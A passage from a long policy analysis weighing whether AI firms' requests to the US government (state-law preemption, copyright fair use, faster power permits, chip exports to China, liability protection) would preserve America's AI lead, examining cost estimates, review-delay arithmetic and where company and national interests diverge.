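Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, described how state laws could lose America its lead in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Hundreds of pending bills could leave companies with fifty different safety standards and reporting duties, he argued. This would raise compliance costs and hurt investment and growth, and China, already close behind, could take the lead. Roberts also complained that California alone might end up dictating policy for the whole country. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* raises a similar concern that a few states will set the national standard. That is a different problem from having fifty standards, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere faces only one, though perhaps a bad one.

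The most specific figure for the benefits of preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

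Of that sum, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener assumed that AI makes the workers who use it 15 per cent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption among contractors by 20 per cent. He multiplied the two to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. This calculation is correct only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If it rises by 20 per cent from its current level, and half of the workers already use AI, the increase is only 10 points and the saving is half as large.

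The other $561 billion would come from taxes. Wagener took a forecast by Penn Wharton that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, applied the usual federal share of 17.3 per cent, and credited the whole gain to preemption. His estimate therefore holds only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years without preemption. Wagener claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly". If preemption increased AI's contribution by 20 per cent, the figure he uses for contracts, the extra tax would be about $112 billion.

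Six months earlier, Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later rejected. The later estimate has smaller contract savings because he lowered the productivity gain from 25 to 15 per cent. Its tax gain is almost three times as large because he let AI's effect on GDP build up over the decade instead of counting the same $120 billion ten times. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) rightly points out that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is not an independent estimate.

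Even a sound version of this estimate would be weak evidence about the lead, because Wagener is measuring diffusion, the spread of AI use across the economy. A consulting firm in Texas can adopt AI more slowly without delaying OpenAI's next model. Diffusion does matter a great deal if winning means using AI widely at home.

### What the state laws require, and what that costs

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Few of them set rules for how frontier AI firms develop models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs to June 2026, identifies three states that have passed such laws: California, New York and Illinois.

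The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, which it may do on the day of release in the system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

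SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted the kind of safety framework the bill requires. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded Anthropic's support for the bill, while CCIA opposed it unless amended.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies as California's SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York adopted California's revenue threshold in an amendment that may ease compliance across states. Some differences remain, including New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a requirement for outside evaluation of models that only Illinois has. But according to Brookings, companies are unlikely to keep different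 safety practices in different states, which makes California's law a national standard in practice. Firms that sell in Europe also have to manage similar risks under the EU AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that they can comply by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework, so preemption would not spare those firms from writing one.

There are cost estimates for such work under several related laws. The most relevant is by Will Rinehart, a critic of New York's bill. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he describes asking several leading language models to read the bill, which then still required regular outside audits, and estimate the hours of compliance work. AEI, the think tank that published his article, had used the same method on a proposed federal reporting rule that also had an official estimate.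 Rinehart (2025) later applied it to California's AB 1018, a much broader bill on automated decisions. For Europe, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates from earlier studies.

| Rule | Estimated by | Cost to one company or system |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Officials, in AEI | 333 hours |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Language models, in AEI | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
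| New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 version | Language models, in Rinehart | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| California's AB 1018 | Language models, in Rinehart | $2 million to $6 million over ten years |
| EU AI Act | Studies in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* | Up to €400,000 for some types of system |

A language model's guess is weak evidence, and Rinehart himself takes the wide range as a sign that the costs are uncertain. But even his highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for these companies. At $300 an hour, that work would cost about $843,000. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model at California's threshold costs around $100 million, so compliance would add less than 1 per cent. Most of the compliance work can also happen while the engineers keep building.

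The same paper on the EU law also cites a higher estimate, that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, or $17 million on a $100 million model. But that estimate dates from 2021, before European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, so it cannot describe what a frontier AI firm pays.

Counting lawyers' hours leaves out the cost of legal risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework, so a cautious firm might hold back a model while its lawyers debate the question. But a fine of this size would hardly make OpenAI or Google give up a release worth much more.

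The better case for preemption concerns laws that states have not yet passed. A future legislature might require a licence for each model, or make developers liable for whatever a customer does with one. CSIS found that the heaviest bills have failed so far while milder ones that mirror industry practice have become law, but the Illinois requirement shows that states can add duties. Preemption would guard against new duties, but it would have a major drawback if Congress replaced the state laws with nothing, because the country would give up existing rules to avoid hypothetical ones. Judging by the existing rules, refusing preemption would probably shorten the American lead by days rather than months.

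### Regulation and innovation in France

Small costs can still change what companies do. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies this effect using a threshold in French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. If these duties discourage innovation, companies just below 50 employees should innovate less, because an innovation that makes them grow would also subject them to these duties.

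According to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, a draft of the study used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007. The economists first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share of innovating firms dropped sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Because firms of different sizes may also differ in other ways, the economists then examined how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Firms normally respond to new demand by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

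Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules work like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits, reducing innovation by about 5.7 per cent and annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. But the harm was confined to incremental patents, apparently because firms willing to cross the threshold preferred to do so with a big invention.

The study supports the firms' general point that regulation can reduce innovation by more than its direct cost would suggest, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. The French effect comes mostly from firms that have a reason to stay small or grow less, and Google is unlikely to keep its revenue under $500 million to avoid SB 53. The French duties also get more expensive as a company hires, whereas writing a safety framework costs about the same for a large company as for a very large one. Patents also don't closely track the quality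 of AI models. The finding about incremental patents could help or hurt the firms' argument, because much AI progress consists of many small improvements.

If the whole 5.7 per cent did carry over and Chinese laboratories kept their pace, American laboratories would lose about two-thirds of a month of progress every year, and a seven-month lead would last about ten years. That would be a real loss, but there would be time to repeal the law if it turned out to be a bad one.

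### The rules Chinese developers face

Chinese developers face comparable rules at home, although OpenAI's claim that state laws favour China assumes they don't. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the country's image. Developers must also use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property.

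A 2024 technical standard sets tests for these duties. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent on questions that a model should not answer. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

These rules concern speech and political control far more than catastrophic risk, and they mostly apply at release. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that does not serve the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it internally without going through the process for public services. The rules therefore probably delay Chinese products more than Chinese research. They are still stricter than SB 53 at release, when a Californian developer only has to publish a document.

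OpenAI is probably right that American states would find it hard to enforce their laws against a company in Hangzhou, and that Beijing won't do much to protect American authors. But the measured gap between the two countries' public models already reflects whatever delay Chinese rules cause. To show that a new American rule would change which country leads, a firm would have to compare the burden the rule adds with the burden Chinese companies already face.

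Chinese policy is not stable either. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that there is already talk of denying foreigners access to China's most advanced models (*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, 2026). A company that built its software on those models could suddenly stop receiving updates.

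### What a delay for review does to the lead

A mandatory review before release would burden American firms much more directly than SB 53 does. Under a June 2026 executive order, the federal government can review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch, but only if the developer agrees. Firms that oppose a longer or compulsory review argue that each month of delay gives China a month to catch up. A simple calculation shows when that is true.

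Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and releases it at once, and a Chinese rival would match it on 1 May. The American lead is four months. If the government requires a three-month review, the release moves to 1 April. A rival that learns nothing from American releases still matches the model on 1 May, and the lead in public models shrinks to one month. But rivals do learn from releases, partly through distillation. If the later release delays the rival by half as long, the rival matches the model in mid-June.

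The lead in public models then lasts 2.5 months, from 1 April to mid-June. The lead in internal use lasts 5.5 months, from 1 January to mid-June, because the American laboratory had the model all along. In this example, the review shortens the public lead by a month and a half and lengthens the internal lead by the same amount.

In general, let *g* be the rival's lag in months, *d* the delay from review, and λ (lambda) the share of that delay that passes to the rival:

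- Lead in public models: *g* − (1 − λ)*d*
- Lead in internal use: *g* + λ*d*

In the example, *g* = 4, *d* = 3 and λ = 0.5. If λ were 1, meaning the rival could only follow what it saw, the public lead would stay at four months and the internal lead would grow to seven.

Which lead matters depends on the type of competition. For a company selling to customers abroad, it is the lead in public models. The lead in internal models counts for more if AI speeds up AI research, or if an army gets early access to an unreleased model. A review that covers only public releases does not shorten that internal lead.

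The value of λ is hard to estimate. Distillation raises it and original research at Chinese laboratories lowers it, but the uncertainty matters little for a short review. With a seven-month lag, about the measured average, a one-month review reduces the public lead to six months if λ is zero and to six and a half if it is one half.

A fixed delay also shifts the release dates only once. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every six months, in January and July, and each model goes through three months of review while the engineers work on the next. Releases move to April and October. Customers get every model three months later, but the delay is still three months after five years.

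The delay from a three-month review accumulates if the laboratory has to wait for the review before it can start on the next model. It might need the revenue from one release to pay for the next training run, or need users' reactions to find out what to fix. It would also have to wait if the review barred internal use and the laboratory relied on its latest model to do research. A six-month cycle then becomes a nine-month cycle, and after four models the laboratory is a year behind its old schedule. Delays also accumulate if government can review four models a year and companies submit six, because the queue grows every year even though each review takes no longer. If AI progress sped up, a rival could gain more capability during the same three months.

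Blocking a model is worse for the firm than delaying it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators warned that customers who can lose access to an American model without notice will turn to Chinese ones. Bresnick agrees that the unpredictability is damaging, but he thinks customers choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easy to adapt. A predictable 30-day review would give customers little extra reason to leave American models.

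### Permission to train on copyrighted work

OpenAI's copyright request was about a future court decision. If American courts ruled that training on copyrighted works is not fair use, American laboratories would have to stop using those works or pay for them, while Chinese laboratories carried on as before.

Refusing OpenAI's request would leave the courts to apply existing law and would not itself take any data away. When OpenAI made the request, the most prominent ruling had gone against an AI company. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that Thomson Reuters had just won a case against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI start-up. Three months later, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books. But one refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the other warned that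 training would often be unlawful if it harmed the market for the originals.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes a more careful case for OpenAI's side in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025). He thinks a ruling against fair use would contradict precedent and be bad policy, and he wants government to affirm the doctrine and be ready to act if the courts reject it. Any action beyond affirming the doctrine can wait until the courts rule. If they uphold fair use, no exemption is needed, and if they don't, Congress will know exactly what they objected to.

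If the courts do reject it, the effect on the lead depends on whether firms can buy what they need. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, about $3,000 a book, gives a rough sense of the cost. It is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. The settlement was for piracy, so it is not the market price of a training licence, but it suggests that the largest companies could afford to pay for a great many books.

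The best argument for OpenAI's position is that money alone would not solve the problem. Much of the text on the internet belongs to millions of people whom no company could track down and bargain with. American law also allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, which could in principle reach $75 billion for half a million books. A court might also order a company to withdraw a finished model. Such rulings could set American laboratories back by many months, and smaller laboratories might not survive them.

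OpenAI seems to think that substitutes for copyrighted training data exist. According to Insurance Journal, it asked for access to government data, which could include health-care information, and told officials that this data could "be particularly important if shifting copyright rules restrict American companies’ access to training data". A company with other sources of useful data may be seriously harmed by losing fair use, but it would still be able to compete.

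So refusing OpenAI's request might do no harm if the courts uphold fair use, but it could cause a severe setback if they reject it and also impose ruinous remedies. If firms instead had to pay for licences, the harm would be mostly financial. Congress could guard against the severe outcome by limiting damages or setting up a licensing scheme, without letting firms train on copyrighted work for free.

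### Power and permits

The firms' argument is most convincing on electricity. Laboratories need computing power to train models and run experiments, and the data centres that provide it need electricity. A two-year wait for a grid connection can therefore delay research directly, whereas publishing a safety framework does not.

In a second letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. It reported that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. To close what it called the "electron gap", OpenAI wanted faster environmental reviews, standard permits for data centres that use advanced cooling, firmer deadlines for grid connections, and federal help where states block transmission lines. It also repeated its request for public money, which officials can assess separately from the permits.

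The comparison with China is weaker evidence than it seems, because those 429 gigawatts also serve China's factories, homes and trains, and they do not make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If a lack of electricity left a fifth of Nvidia's new chips idle, the rest would still provide about twenty times as much computing power as Huawei's, based on the estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites. Not all of those Nvidia chips go to American companies, but slow permits could still hold back American laboratories without allowing China to catch up.

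Permits are also only one cause of delay. OpenAI reports that critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive, and that its plans for the next five years would need an estimated 20 per cent of the country's existing workers in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. These waits overlap. If a data centre needs a permit that takes four years and transformers that take two, cutting the permit to two years opens the site two years earlier, but cutting it further gains nothing because the transformers still haven't arrived. To know what faster permits would add to the lead, officials would need to know for how many projects the permit is the longest wait, a figure that OpenAI's letter does not include.

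OpenAI's own progress makes the emergency look less severe. In the same letter, it reported nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and said it expected to secure its full ten-gigawatt commitment ahead of schedule. These figures cover planned rather than running capacity, and the worst delays may come later, but they show that OpenAI could still find sites and investors under the existing rules.

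Even so, refusing every request on electricity would probably reduce the American lead more than refusing preemption would. The delay could plausibly range from very little, for companies that can generate their own electricity, to a year or more, for a large project waiting for a slow grid connection. The country would lose less time than that project, since a company can train its next model at another site.

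Timing should decide which of these requests officials take up first. OpenAI's main example of delay, the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest, took 13 years to complete. Faster permits for a line that starts now may help only in the 2030s, long after the years Anthropic expects to be decisive. OpenAI also wants data centres to be allowed to connect before grid upgrades are complete, if they cut their use when power runs short. Texas already connects new projects in roughly this way. If the rest of the country did the same, laboratories could get more computing power within the next few years without a new line.

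## Where a firm's gain and the nation's gain part

Even when a measure would protect the American lead, the company that asked for it gets most of the immediate benefit. Premise 4 is that the nation gains along with the company.

A firm's gain often benefits the nation too. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Nvidia kept 56 per cent of its $130 billion revenue as net profit in its 2025 financial year. The federal government taxes profits like these. Data centres also create work for electricians, mechanics and other skilled tradespeople.

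American forces already use AI in their operations, and they can get the best models more easily from an American company than from a Chinese one. Even so, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a contract dispute for part of 2026 over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. Allies' reliance on American technology also matters. Huawei came to dominate the world market for 5G networks, and Gertz and Kilcrease want to prevent a similar outcome in AI. If other countries build their data centres with American chips, Washington can attach conditions to the supply.

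But a firm can also gain at the country's expense. It might sell products that strengthen the rival country, or leave people who never bought its product to bear part of the cost. It might keep prices high when the country would gain more from wide use. It might also become so important that the public has to rescue it.

### Nvidia's case for selling chips to China

The dispute over chip exports is the best test of premise 4, because two leading American companies both cite competition with China but ask for opposite policies.

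The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. The company had a lot to lose, because it had held about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market and had earned 13 per cent of its revenue in China, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

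Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chip makers, who then grow strong enough to compete abroad. He also argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to rework much of that code to switch to Huawei's. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes his warning to Congress that America cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on what Nvidia sells.

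Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the opposite view in January 2026. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote. He expects China to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does. That will take many years, and he thinks American sales would only give China a boost in the meantime.

Each company is asking for what suits its business. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion a year. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and with other buyers for scarce chips, so it benefits when fewer chips go to China. Either company could still be right about policy. But because they want opposite policies on chip sales to China, a government can't treat every leading firm's gain as the nation's gain.

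### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has both restricted and allowed sales of Nvidia's chips to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration reversed the decision, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds from H20 sales to China. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, though not Nvidia's best.

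According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip while withholding the newest ones could slow China's push for independence without giving away the American lead. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Third-party laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country.

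Then the Chinese government held up the sales. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports two likely reasons. Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and it worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since each one had to pass through American territory. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies got about 10,000 each.

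In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had just lost his job after reports of an affair with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possibly aiding China's spy agency. He was back within 11 days, at Trump's behest.

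The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been legally renting time on them in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to those countries and two others, and to any foreign data centre that would supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide. It also said it trusts the authorities to decide which chips may go to restricted countries and in what quantity, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

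As of early December 2026, China is not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia no longer ships the older ones it had permission to sell.

### What Nvidia gained and what China could have gained

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the government's licensing data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. For scale, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, forecasts that China's AI computing power will equal 1.7 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The H100 has about the same processing power as the H200, so the chip counts can be roughly compared.

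| | Chips | Compared with China's forecast total of 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million | 200 per cent |
| Commerce Department approved | 879,000 | 52 per cent |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 35 per cent |

China has received far fewer chips than the US has approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been very few shipments. Still, the licensed chips alone would increase China's computing power by about half, if the forecast does not already include them. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

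Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion a quarter come to $9.6 billion a year, less than a fifth of the market Huang described. The public's share was at most about $600 million for the quarter, if the 25 per cent tariff applied to every sale.

Nvidia may lose little when Washington closes a market such as China, at least while chips are scarce. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Kress answered that the rule would not affect total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for newer chips.

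The sales can raise America's share of the chip market but hurt other American companies by lowering its share of the market for models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that buyers of American chips don't have to run American models on them. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open-source models.

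### Do bans speed up Chinese chip making?

Evidence supports Huang's claim about Huawei. Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after 2022, and according to Chan's figures, those chips have since taken much of the Chinese market from Nvidia. Huawei's published roadmap had no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. By December 2026, the company was promising its next chip, apparently the same one, for the first quarter of 2027. Huawei may not meet that date, but it clearly sees a reason to hurry.

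The best evidence against Huang's argument that American bans are what protect Huawei from competition is that the Chinese government kept most H200s out even after the United States allowed their sale. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators also considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to show that they were buying Chinese chips too. Beijing was already trying to build a domestic chip industry before the controls, having set up its national chip fund in 2014.

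Huawei's main problem is production. AI Frontiers estimates that Huawei made 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than Chinese customers wanted, and reports that it depends on imported high-bandwidth memory, which American controls also restrict. Because Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it does not lose many sales when Nvidia returns to China. A ban does give Huawei users with no alternative, who have to find and fix the faults in its software, but this benefit builds up slowly.

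The answer therefore depends a lot on how long the contest will last. Chip sales give China computing power within months, while any harm they do to Huawei would take years to appear. Anyone who thinks, as Anthropic does, that the next two years will matter most should oppose the sales. Huang's case is stronger if the contest lasts several decades, though Beijing's refusal to let the chips in weakens it even then.

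Bans also work less well than intended. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that 23 per cent of China's AI computing power comes from abroad. Now that the US has restricted remote access, several Chinese laboratories are reportedly stretching the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. That report is early and second-hand, but if it is correct, export rules affect the American lead far more than a law like California's SB 53 does.

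Nvidia's interest and the country's also differ on enforcement. For years Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The company had confirmed a year earlier that it could check which country a chip was operating in, but it opposed a bill to require such checks. It began requiring them of some foreign cloud companies only days before the hearing.

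At that hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether companies can handle the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also shows the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. Both senators treated Nvidia's gain as separate from the nation's, while the White House had helped to bring Nvidia's chief executive back.

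### Which customers pay for safety

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. For example, a company that dropped its safeguards against misuse would save money on computing power, but if a criminal then used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the harm. Gertz and Kilcrease cite estimates that such safeguards take up between 5 and 16 per cent of the computing power that a leading model needs to answer its users.

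Courts are already hearing cases about such costs. Some concern people who talked intensively with chatbots before killing themselves or someone else. A murder victim in such a case may never have used the chatbot, and it remains uncertain whether its maker has to pay anything.

Customers can make a firm take these costs seriously if they would suffer from them too. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore ask who buys AI, and find that the answer differs across four markets:

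- Businesses tend to be cautious. A power company that lets AI run its equipment could face lawsuits and a ruined reputation if something went wrong, so it will pay for a model that behaves predictably.
- Consumers demand less. They may worry about their own passwords, but they have little reason to pay more for a model that is harder to use against somebody else's bank. Companies that serve them earn money from user numbers and attention.
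- Governments want reliability, above all for military systems, and they have more reason than any other customer to care about catastrophes. They may also press a company to remove safeguards that get in the way of soldiers or the police.
- Some firms use their best models only internally, for example to write the next model or to trade shares. Few outsiders can misuse such a model, but no customer checks it either, and it might leak.

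AI insiders generally expect businesses to become the largest market for AI. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030. That would bring AI companies' profit motive closer to the public interest, since they would compete to show that their models are reliable.

But even a careful buyer may not be able to tell which model is safe. When developers release a new model, they write its technical documents mainly for other developers. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't price the risk. Gertz and Kilcrease interviewed dozens of people in industry and government but don't claim to show that any market structure causes better or worse security. Their paper is most useful as a guide to where officials should expect trouble.

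It also casts doubt on OpenAI's request for liability protection. Liability is one of the few ways to make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers, which is the harm customers are least likely to press it to prevent. Protection from liability would make OpenAI richer by leaving more of the cost with the public.

### High prices and wide use

A company can also profit from limiting competition or charging high prices. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year, so on average it sold its products for four times what they cost to make. American laboratories pay those prices, and computing power is one of the main limits on their research. A price cut might not help the country much in the short run, because factories in Taiwan can make only so many advanced chips, and the cut would mostly move profit from Nvidia to its customers. Once factories can make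 more chips, high prices will keep out buyers who could have used them.

Nvidia's competitors, including Google and Amazon, had about a third of the market for AI chips by the end of 2025. But Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it tied its investments in OpenAI to promises to buy Nvidia chips. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that deals like this could limit competition.

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less to use than comparable closed ones, and the leading ones are mostly Chinese. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI suggested that America's closest partners consider banning Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Those risks are real in some settings, and Gertz and Kilcrease also favour restrictions where the danger justifies them. But a broad ban would bring OpenAI more customers while making some small businesses pay up to ten times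 as much for a model that suited them no better.

Revenue is a poor measure of what the country gains. Suppose a company can sell a model to 1 million people for $200 a year or to 10 million people for $15 a year. It chooses the high price because that brings in $200 million a year rather than $150 million, even though ten times as many people would have the model at the low price.

### Does power come from invention or from use?

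How much those missing users matter depends on where national power comes from. Many scholars have thought that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. George Modelski and William Thompson made this case in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). On that view, the success of OpenAI or Nvidia is nearly the same as the country's success.

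Jeffrey Ding, whose reply to Anthropic came up earlier, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In his theory, they raise productivity only after factories, offices and farms have reorganised around them, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. According to Ding, spreading a technology depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and close ties between universities and industry than on a few brilliant inventors.

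He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise mainly to the spread of iron machinery, which its many skilled mechanics could install and adapt, rather than to the cotton industry that other accounts often credit. In the second, the United States became the leading economy even though Germany led the world in chemicals. The United States had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s that many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding's explanation is that American companies adopted computers more widely and could hire more software engineers.

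There are good objections to Ding's theory. It rests on only three cases, and Britain and the United States were also great inventors, so it is hard to separate the effect of invention from the effect of use. The theory mainly explains economic growth, so it applies less to cyberattacks. AI may also spread faster than electricity did because it can help install itself, for example by rewriting a company's old software. That is one reason to think, as Anthropic does, that the best models will drive adoption. Still, laboratories have released a series of stronger models, and many businesses have yet to use any of them.

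Gertz and Kilcrease cite Census Bureau surveys in which only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any purpose, and few others expected to start within six months. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 put the United States 24th in the world by the share of working-age people who used generative AI, at about 28 per cent, and China lower still. The comparison with China is rough because Microsoft can see less of what people do there. But the United States clearly did not lead in use, even though it had the best models. Gertz and Kilcrease also think China is more competitive in applications than in models, partly because developers can build on free Chinese models.

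If Ding is even partly right, the country would gain a great deal from training more engineers and from cheap, reliable models that hospitals and machine shops can use. Policies that promote these may benefit a frontier AI firm, but they also benefit its competitors, so the firm has less reason to lobby for them.

### A firm too important to fail

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. The idea was that lenders would lend more, at lower interest, if the government guaranteed the loans. If lenders wanted 9 per cent on a $10 billion loan without the guarantee and 5 per cent with it, the company would save $400 million a year, and taxpayers would owe up to $10 billion if it couldn't repay.

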